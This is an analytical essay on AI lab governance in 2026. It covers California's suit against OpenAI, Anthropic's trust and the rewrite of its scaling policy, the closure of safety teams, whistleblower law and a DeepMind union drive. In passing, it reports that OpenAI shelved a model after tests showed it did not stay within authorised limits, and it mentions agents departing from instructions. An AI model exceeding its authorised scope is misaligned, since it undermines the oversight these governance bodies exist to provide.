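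Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit and the company as defendants and alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". The state brings two claims, one under its unfair competition law and one for public nuisance, but does not claim breach of the memorandum. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that the state seeks court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. No court had yet ruled on the allegations.

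Bonta may have found the general laws easier to use. To show that directors had breached the mission-only duty, he would need evidence of what they considered, whereas for unfair competition he can point to what OpenAI told the public and what its agents did. The lawsuit still shows that he is prepared to go to court over safety at OpenAI, which makes it more credible that he would enforce the memorandum.

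OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the breach, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions. He did not mention the committee in the remarks the agency quoted.

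### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported the decision and linked it to internal tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. It does not appear to be public who at OpenAI made the decision or what part, if any, the committee played.

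The committee may have refused its approval, management may have acted on the test results without being asked, or management may have expected a refusal and withdrawn the model first. In the last case, the committee has more influence than its two formal requests suggest, because a veto can influence decisions even when it isn't used. But management also had its own good reasons to hold the model back after a summer of security incidents and with a state investigation under way.

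The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's pause that September in training and testing its most capable models. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI later presented the pause as its own safety decision, made despite a real competitive disadvantage. If so, management can put safety first without an order from the committee, at least under that much outside pressure. OpenAI could clear up the committee's role by publishing the dates and outcomes of the committee's reviews, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker.

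### The second director, the mission report and a stock market listing

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have one director besides Kolter serving only on the nonprofit's board. In July it added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, but they were joining both boards, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano to the committee and to the nonprofit's board only. That made Not For Private Gain's complaint that the seat was still empty out of date. The California text refers to "one current NFP director", which could mean someone already on the board in 2025, but the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the condition.

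Christiano helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback while he worked at OpenAI, which he left in 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that there was "a meaningful risk" that AI would soon escape human control irreversibly, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

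His appointment is evidence against the worry that a company will give a veto only to people who are unlikely to use it. Altman is the only member of management on the nonprofit's board, so management did not formally make the choice. But it is only one appointment, and the board made it while OpenAI's safety record was under intense scrutiny. The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests it was a public relations move. Even now, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If the committee's other members have not changed, three of its five members still sit on both boards.

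The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and there was no public sign of one by early December, more than a year after the restructuring. Clause 17 gives no date for the first report, so OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of the calendar year. The clause also does not require the report to mention the committee. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose in the report when the committee delayed models, what resources the committee has, and what it knew before the breach.

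In June 2026 OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). In December a 2027 listing was still only a hope, so it has not yet changed the committee's position. A listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to create new shares that carry a vote on directors, or to amend its charter in ways that specifically weaken the Class N shares. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive a listing.

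New shares would, however, dilute the nonprofit's ordinary stake, which helps protect directors from removal by other shareholders. If every ordinary share carries one vote and all of them vote, a nonprofit with 26 per cent can block a director's removal unless about 90 per cent of the other votes favour it. Not For Private Gain estimates that a funding round in March 2026 may have reduced the stake to 22.3 per cent. At that level the threshold would be about 86 per cent, and with a 15 per cent stake it would be 78 per cent. Outside shareholders would still find it difficult to remove a director who had backed an expensive delay, and the nonprofit would name her successor.

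Pressure for revenue is the more immediate problem. OpenAI's annualised revenue in November was nearly 20 per cent below its internal forecast, partly because customers were not very enthusiastic about its newest model, GPT-6.2, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Delaying the next model would therefore cost the company more than usual while it prepares to sell shares to the public. The committee's members may not take shareholders' losses into account, but most of them probably hear about the shortfall at board meetings.

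## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Responsible Scaling Policy

At OpenAI, most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic instead gave the right to elect directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. The trustees choose directors who can approve or stop a release, but they cannot do so themselves. Their majority on the board also depends on one seat that they can fill only with the consent of a committee the founders will probably control.

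### Five trustees and one share

In 2023 Anthropic created Class T stock for the trust. It carries no right to profits and is mainly used to elect and remove directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. These steps depended on dates and on how much money the company had raised, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

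The trust's five trustees choose their own successors in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined them. Shareholders have no vote on who becomes a trustee. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee in 2026, was one of the first five trustees.

The trustees receive advance notice of certain major corporate actions, which gives them time to object but no veto. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, management also shared its release decisions with them.

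In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi argues that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. This may not matter much in ordinary times, because trustees don't have to test models themselves. It would matter in a dispute, when they would have to judge whether a director was right to accept management's account of a model's dangers.

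### The seventh director

Before its listing, Anthropic had to file a prospectus with the American securities regulator. The cover of that prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), states that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that four of the seven directors are Class T.

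According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust nominates the director for the fourth board seat, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee.

| Seats | Who fills them | Who can remove the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone | The trust alone |
| One | The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | The trust, with the same consent |
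| Three | Other shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes | The same shareholders |

HeadTopics reports that the founders are likely to control the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", where a single holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. So the trust's majority legally allows a founder to help decide whether the trust gets its fourth director.

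Neither side can fill the seat alone, which may lead both to accept someone moderate. But the trustees can count on only three of the seven votes, and they need four to overrule or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### How the trust could lose its powers

Delaware law ordinarily gives a class of shareholders a vote on any charter amendment that would take away the special rights of their shares. Anthropic deliberately weakened this protection, which would otherwise have let the trustees block the removal of their own powers. Under the 2023 terms, the company and the trustees would normally agree on changes, but a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. Anthropic justified this exception on the grounds that the trust was experimental, since a badly designed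 trust might otherwise have been impossible to fix.

The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the trust's details. Without them, outsiders could not tell how hard it would be for investors to abolish the trust. Anthropic also had not shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. The complaint was fair, because Anthropic cited the trust as a reason to believe its promises.

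The listing has made the founders, rather than outside investors, the main threat to the trust. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which always carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Public investors have one vote per share, but they cannot outvote the founders even if all of them vote together. Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion, but thezvi notes that they receive stock without ordinary voting rights.

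The founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus. Employees other than the founders receive another special class of shares, Class E, which has no economic value and carries votes only on certain matters. Each employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

Anthropic's staff therefore have a formal role in deciding what happens to a safety body, which is rare at an AI company. But safety staff cannot use this power to stop a release or to initiate anything on their own. If the founders tried to overrule the trustees, employees could presumably refuse to go along, and those who had pledged the most shares would have the most influence. A safety researcher who had pledged no shares might have no vote.

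The founders' control is not permanent. If fewer than three of them remain in the founders' company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Five founders would have to leave to start this process, which would take about a year and a half. Selling shares would do little to speed this up, because a founder can sell or give away 98 per cent of the stock they held at the listing before losing their vote, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

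After that, the trust would have the most power on the board. Directors would also serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would come up at a time, making a quick takeover harder. thezvi doubts that this will matter during the most dangerous period, because Anthropic expects AI to transform the world well before the founders' control is likely to end.

### Who can go to court

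Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named people. It therefore has no beneficiaries who can sue trustees for neglecting their duties, as an ordinary trust does, and someone else needs the right to enforce it. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the 2023 agreement gave that right to the company and to groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. Employees don't have the right simply because they work there, and the public doesn't have it either, although the trust's purpose is to benefit humanity.

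The listing has made it far easier for shareholders to sue directors over how they balance shareholders' interests against Anthropic's public purpose. Bringing such a claim used to require 2 per cent of the stock, but at a listed company $2 million worth is enough. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so 2 per cent would have been about $22 billion. A $2 million stake is roughly 24,000 shares, which a few long-serving employees could probably pool.

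This gives staff who own shares a standing they did not have in practice before November. They would probably still lose against a board that had weighed the danger, but a lawsuit that survived long enough might force the company to hand over board papers.

### A release that the trustees oppose

Suppose that Anthropic plans to release a model on Friday, and on Monday the trustees conclude that its safeguards are inadequate.

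That week, the trustees can put their case to Dario Amodei and the board. They cannot order a delay, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* confirms that they cannot directly dismiss him. If all four Class T directors agree with the trustees, the board can vote four to three to postpone the release, and can replace a chief executive who refuses. If one of the three directors whom the trust alone elects disagrees, the trustees can remove that director. Only the trustees vote on those seats, so they could probably do this within days unless the charter sets a slower procedure.

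The fourth director is the likely obstacle. If that director sides with management, the trustees have three votes and cannot remove the director without the nominating committee's consent, so the model is released on Friday.

Over the following year, the trustees can elect directors who know more about AI safety or who take a harder line. They can also propose a new person for the fourth seat, but the committee can refuse. Under Delaware's default rule, directors stay in office until someone succeeds them, so a stalemate would keep the existing director in place. Trustees could also object publicly or resign, but the remaining trustees would choose replacements for any who resigned.

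Four of the seven founders are enough to direct the Class F vote on ordinary matters, so they could respond by replacing any of the three other directors who had sided with the trustees. With the employees' support, they could also overrule the trust itself. Outside shareholders can do little except sell their shares or sue.

The same rule could help the trustees. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* observes that the arrangement spreads power beyond Dario Amodei to a close group of colleagues. If four other founders thought the model was dangerous, they could use the Class F vote to elect three new directors who agreed with the trust's three, making six votes out of seven. Some founders have worked on safety, including Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of AI models. A safety employee at Anthropic may have more influence by persuading four founders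 than by persuading five trustees.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. When the company filed its prospectus, the committee's members were Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom the trust appointed to the board, according to Anthropic. Press accounts of the filing do not mention a power to halt releases, which OpenAI's committee has.

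### The Responsible Scaling Officer and reports from staff

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy governed releases more directly than the trust did. Version 2.2 made one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying it out. The officer approved decisions on training and deployment, checked major contracts against the policy, interpreted it in unclear cases and reported serious breaches to the board.

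Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. His seniority made him hard to ignore, and he now has one of the seven votes on how the founders use their share. But he was also policing the policy at a business he had helped build and owned a large part of. An officer from outside would have had less to lose from a delay, but probably also less influence over Dario Amodei.

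Employees could report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously. Version 2.2 committed Anthropic to protect those employees from retaliation, investigate their reports, and correct any breach it confirmed. Complaints about the officer's own conduct could go to one or more directors. That exception was sensible, but the officer would still handle complaints about his fellow founders.

Anthropic promised protection against retaliation in a company policy, but that promise did not by itself give an employee a claim in court. Anonymity helps only while nobody can guess who wrote the report, and on a small testing team the technical details may reveal the author. State law offers firmer protection, and Anthropic can't amend it.

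### The rewrite of February 2026

The best-known part of the policy was a pledge to stop training or deploying a model if it became capable enough to need stronger safeguards, until Anthropic could provide them. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

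The new version replaces the pledge with two kinds of document. Frontier Safety Roadmaps set out the safeguards Anthropic intends to build, as public goals rather than firm commitments. Risk Reports describe the dangers of its models and how the company is dealing with them.

Anthropic's main argument was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. Developers with weaker safeguards would carry on and set the pace, while the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also argued that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards. Kaplan told Time magazine that it made little sense to be bound by unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead.

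Critics argue that the pledge to wait mattered only in a race, since a company with no close rivals would lose little by waiting. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never trigger an alarm.

The new condition is also hard to apply. In his commentary on the prospectus, thezvi judged that Anthropic clearly had the best model available, at least until OpenAI released its next ones. Anthropic decides whether a lead like that counts as significant, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

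The dispute is largely about what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped. If they would carry on at the same speed, Anthropic would lose influence by pausing and the public would gain little. If a pause would embarrass them into slowing down or prompt governments to act, Anthropic gave up something valuable when it dropped the pledge. Nobody has tested this, because Anthropic dropped the pledge before it led to a long and costly pause. There is some merit in withdrawing a promise openly instead of breaking it later, but the people who joined or trusted Anthropic because of the promise had no say in the decision.

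Under version 2.2, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. The trustees could therefore comment on the rewrite but not veto it. The board already included directors the trustees had elected, such as the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, but this did not guarantee that the pledge would survive.

### What an employee could cite before and after

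An employee who found in January 2026 that a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic had built could cite the pledge to pause. To release the model anyway, management would have to dispute her finding, change the policy or break it openly. She could report the breach anonymously, and the officer would have to investigate. This is real leverage inside a company that cares about its reputation, although no contract or court backs it.

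In March she makes the same finding. Management can now agree with her about the safeguards, point to a competitor with a similar model, and release. Anthropic has taken away her best argument, though her job and her right to complain are unchanged. She has no breach of the old pledge to report, so an anonymous channel is of little use to her on that point.

The rewrite also left California less to enforce, because the state cannot fine a company for breaking a commitment that the company has removed from its framework.

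### What the listing changes

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares in its stock market debut and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The new shareholders cannot vote out the trust's directors or outvote the founders, so the listing puts little legal pressure on anyone to release a model early. However, the share price now shows every day how investors react to the company's decisions. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the press that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly.

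Delaying a model could be very costly. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. That year's payments are slightly more than four times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing and received about $79 billion from it. Together, those sums would cover the year's payments about three times over, so Anthropic could afford to hold back a model for several months.

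Employees now have more at stake as well. Those who are not founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day, but most existing holders may have to wait up to 180 days, until about May 2027, to sell the rest. A delay that pushed down the share price before then would cost them money, much as Altman's dismissal threatened the share sale at OpenAI in 2023. If the founders asked employees to help overrule the trust during those months, they would vote with that possible loss in mind.

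On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He attached no condition about competitors, so the promise is broader than the policy Anthropic adopted in February. It is also hard to reconcile with the prospectus, which thezvi reads to mean that Anthropic would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. An employee can quote Amodei's words when arguing about a release. Investors might try to sue if the words proved misleading, but American courts often find such general assurances too vague to support a claim.

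## Safety teams moved or disbanded at Google and OpenAI

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust rest on legal documents that management cannot rewrite alone. The teams that test models and supply these bodies with evidence rarely have such protection. Since 2024 Google and OpenAI have moved or closed several of these teams, and there is no public evidence that either company needed anyone's permission.

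### Google's responsibility team

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving a team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind, which builds its Gemini models, to global affairs, which runs its lobbying and public policy. The team tests how much models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a newsletter's account of the Journal's story. The move was due in early September as part of a wider reorganisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

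As far as public documents show, responsibility staff advised on releases but did not decide them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes ethics and safety reviews before that model's release, and tests in which specialists from outside the development team tried to make the model misbehave. The purpose was to improve the model and "inform decision-making". The testers found that the model gave accurate and occasionally actionable information about weapons, but generally not enough to significantly help attackers with low to medium resources. For child safety, however, expert teams had set "required launch thresholds", which the model met. The card doesn't identify who could have waived them.

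DeepMind also had two senior review groups, described in Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president for responsibility Helen King, evaluates projects against Google's AI principles, "advising and partnering with" the teams that run them. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, handles extreme risks from more powerful future systems. The description gives neither council an explicit power to block a release.

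Staff told their managers that the transfer would make them less independent and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. DIGITIMES also reports concern that the team would get worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

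In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made nearly the opposite argument when he moved responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind. He wrote in *Building for our AI future* that they were moving "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The 90 people who moved in 2026 may not be the same people, but their objection is much the same as the reason Pichai gave.

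There is a reasonable case for separating testers from the unit whose work they test. Internal auditors are also separate, but they report to the board. This team now belongs to an organisation that has to persuade politicians to trust Google, which is harder after an alarming test result. Whether the team has lost influence depends mainly on whether it still gets new models early enough to test them properly and whether its head can take a bad result straight to the person who approves the release. Google does not appear to have explained either point since the move, and there is no public evidence yet that the move has changed a release.

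The transfer followed Google's announcement on 5 August 2026 that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would step down as chief executive and become chairman. Fortune (2026) reported that staff in the London office wondered whether he would keep any real influence, and whether Google was completing a shift of power to its Californian headquarters. DeepMind's leaders had spent years trying to put some of their work beyond Google's control.

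### DeepMind's bid for independence

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders got a promise that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes, according to TIME. They then negotiated for more autonomy, but the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it.

The founders had asked, among other things, for an independent legal structure for their most sensitive research, arguing that no single company should control powerful AI. They reportedly considered a company limited by guarantee, a form British nonprofits often use. Such a company has members instead of shareholders. The members choose its directors and promise to contribute a small sum if it fails. Google could therefore have paid for the research without owning the body that decided what to do with it.

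Google could refuse the request because it owned DeepMind. A parent company that owns all the shares picks the directors and can rewrite the subsidiary's constitution. Granting the request would have meant giving up control of research Google had bought, and probably still paying for it. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent forgave a debt of £1.1 billion. Google's directors would have struggled to explain to shareholders why they were giving away something so expensive.

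No outside official had an obvious reason to intervene either. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI because a charity controlled it, but DeepMind had been an ordinary private company before the sale. DeepMind's founders could threaten to resign, which might have hurt Google considerably. They had more leverage in 2014, when they could have refused to sell unless Google accepted a structure it could not later undo.

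Formal independence might also have helped less than the founders hoped. A separate DeepMind would still have needed Google's money and computers, and a sponsor may cut the budget of a lab that blocks its products. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team, instead of separating it.

### Superalignment and its share of computing power

OpenAI created its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, under the researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In the announcement, OpenAI also dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models.

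OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power covered only what it had secured by July 2023, not later purchases. If the company's supply then grew fivefold, that amount would be only 4 per cent of the total. OpenAI also published no schedule, so the team could not easily show that a delivery was late.

Sutskever and Leike announced on 14 May 2024 that they were leaving. Three days later OpenAI confirmed that Superalignment would no longer be a separate team, and said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. Leike wrote the same day that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the following week that the team had never received the share of computing power it was promised, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. Fortune's sources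 were anonymous, but Leike's public complaint is consistent with their account.

Nobody on the team had an obvious way to enforce the promise. OpenAI had made it in a public announcement, and the team was not a legal entity that could sue. A researcher who had joined because of the promise might have argued that the company misled her, but she would have been seeking money for herself rather than processors for the team.

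Closing the Superalignment team did not directly change who decided on releases, since the team did long-term research and had no formal part in those decisions. OpenAI continued its alignment research under John Schulman, a co-founder, though he left for Anthropic that August. Eleven days after confirming the team's end, OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee.

### Later closures at OpenAI

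Three more teams followed, although OpenAI disputes the most recent case:

| Team | Its work | When it ended | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI smarter than people | May 2024 | It was integrating the work across its research |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for more capable AI | October 2024 | It supported the leader's decision to do policy research elsewhere; members joined other teams |
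| Mission Alignment | Explaining and promoting OpenAI's mission, inside the company and outside | February 2026, when the news became public | Routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company |
| Preparedness | Testing models for dangerous abilities | July 2026, according to the Financial Times | It disputed the report |

Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, announced that the team was ending when he resigned. He wanted to publish more freely and be more independent of the industry. The newsletter Platformer broke the news about Mission Alignment, a group of six or seven people. Its leader, Josh Achiam, stayed at OpenAI as chief futurist.

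A company can also change a team by moving its leader. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, to a new research job focused on AI reasoning. OpenAI said he would continue to work on safety.

OpenAI's explanations may be true. A safety researcher who sits with the people training a model may notice problems sooner than one in a separate department. But a separate team has a leader whose main job is safety, and members who can object together. After a reorganisation, each member answers to a manager with other goals. Outsiders could judge the effect better if OpenAI published how many people and how much computing power it devoted to safety before and after each change. A list of closed teams lacks those figures and leaves out any new teams that took over the work.

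Preparedness matters most here because its tests inform decisions about releases. OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware don't require it to keep any particular testing team. If the Financial Times is right, the safety committee still has its veto but has lost the team that produced much of the evidence it would base a veto on. Its members can still insist on test results, but they have to know which ones to ask for.

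### What employment law protects

An employer may normally reassign staff, change who reports to whom and close a team. In the United States, where most staff work at will, it rarely needs a particular reason. British law adds some procedure, such as consulting staff representatives when an employer plans 20 or more redundancies at one workplace within 90 days, but the employer still makes the decision. DeepMind staff in London have campaigned for union recognition, which might give them a collective voice in a future reorganisation.

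Retaliation law limits this freedom. It forbids employers from punishing someone for a protected disclosure, meaning a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law covers. The protection applies only to the person who made the report, not to her team, and the employer can still reorganise as long as it doesn't harm her because of the report.

The link between an employee's concerns and their dismissal is often the hardest part of a retaliation case to prove. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, in April 2024 after he was accused of leaking information. He said the company told him that a major reason was a security memo he had shared with directors. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. No court has ruled on which account is right.

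Leike and Brundage would have had even weaker grounds for a claim because they resigned. An employee who resigns usually has to show that the employer made her position intolerable, and being unable to get enough computing power would rarely count.

### A team closed two months after a warning

Suppose a woman leads a team of ten testers at a company in California. On 1 March she writes to a vice president that a new model gives beginners usable help in growing a dangerous virus. On 1 May the company closes her team, dismisses her and moves the other nine to product groups.

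She first has to show that the law protects her report. California's general whistleblower statute covers reports to a superior about a suspected breach of the law, so she would have been wise to name the rule she thought the company was breaking. SB 53, the state's AI safety law, also protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers. Under either law, she needs reasonable grounds for believing the model was dangerous, but she doesn't have to prove that it was.

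To connect the report to her dismissal, she must then show that the people who closed the team knew about her warning and that it contributed to their decision. A gap of two months looks suspicious, but the timing alone may not persuade a court. A message complaining that her team "keeps blocking launches" would help her much more, as would evidence that the company closed no other team that spring.

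If she succeeds, California law requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A January budget that already listed her team and her job for elimination could be enough, but a plan written in April would look like an excuse.

She might recover lost pay and win other compensation and perhaps a job. The court would be very unlikely to order the company to rebuild the team, restore its access to unreleased models or wait for its approval before a launch. The nine testers would stay in their product groups, since they made no report of their own and have no obvious claim.

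A more careful company could have closed the team and still kept her out of court by leaving her with the same salary, a senior title and interesting work. California's Supreme Court held in *Yanowitz v. L'Oreal* (2005) that retaliation must materially affect the terms, conditions or privileges of someone's employment. Her case would then be much harder, though losing a team might still meet that test, particularly if it damaged her prospects of promotion.

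The law may still give the team some indirect protection. A company's lawyers would probably advise against closing a team weeks after its leader reported a danger, because a lawsuit could expose internal messages. That might keep the testers in place for a few more months, possibly long enough to cover the release she was worried about. After that, the company could close the team in the next ordinary reorganisation, with a budget and a business reason already documented.

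## The union recognition campaign at Google DeepMind in London

Retaliation law may protect an employee who reports a danger, but it gives staff no say in what the company decides next. Google DeepMind staff in London are trying to gain that say through a union. If they win recognition, Google must by law negotiate with the union over pay, hours and holidays. Most of the campaigners' demands, including an end to certain military contracts, fall outside those three subjects.

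### From the members' vote to the application

The campaign began in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons development. Google had made the pledge in 2018 after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal. Campaigners also object to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government.

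That spring, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition. Novara Media's *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise* (2026) reported the vote on 6 May, and the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) also dates it to May. Only union members took part, and Fortune (2026) noted that there had been no vote among DeepMind's general employees. The number of CWU members at DeepMind does not appear to be public, so the result is weak evidence of what the rest of the staff want.

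In early May the CWU and Unite, a large general union, wrote jointly to Google's UK head, Debbie Weinstein, to ask for recognition. On 19 May DeepMind's leaders refused but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. The company told staff by email that the talks could lead to a formal vote within months and that joining a union would not affect how it treated anyone, according to the Croatian site tportal in *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*. One DeepMind researcher, a member of the CWU's technology branch, was already suing Google, claiming it had unfairly dismissed them after they protested against its work for the Israeli government. Google disputes the claim.

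The talks did not produce an agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had listened to supporters and opponents of a union and acted in good faith throughout. On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the state body that can impose recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report by WIRED. The organisers emailed all UK staff the same day to say they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". Three weeks earlier, two researchers who had resigned over Google's military work had disclosed a contract term banning them for life from criticising the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest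 Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

It is unclear how far the application has got. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, described the vote on 1 December as "upcoming", but there was no public sign by then that the Central Arbitration Committee had accepted the application or ordered a ballot. Some confusion may come from an earlier case between the same two unions and Google UK. The committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) for that case is dated 21 November 2025, almost six months before the unions' request to DeepMind, so it cannot be a ruling on the current application.

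### How a union wins recognition

Schedule A1 to the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 sets out the procedure, which the Employment Rights Act 2025 made much easier for unions. The union first sends a written request to the employer, which must have at least 21 workers. The employer has 10 working days to reply. If it offers to negotiate, as Google did, the two sides get another 20 working days, which they can agree to extend (Muvija M, Reuters, 2026). If the talks fail, the union can go to the committee.

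The committee first decides whether to accept the application. The union must show that at least 10 per cent of the workers it wants to represent are members. Until April 2026, it also had to show that a majority of those workers would probably support recognition, and unions often gathered petitions as evidence. That requirement no longer applies, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026).

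An employer's existing agreement with another union can block an application for recognition, even if it covers only one of the workers concerned. Google's recent deal with a third union, Prospect, should not block an application by the CWU and Unite, because it gives Prospect no right to bargain and leaves out DeepMind. *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the deal lets Prospect speak to Google employees across the UK. *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees* (UA.News) reports that Prospect can hold meetings in Google's offices and recruit among about 7,000 staff, though not at DeepMind. Google said it signed the deal to comply with the new employment law, which gives unions a right of access to workplaces.

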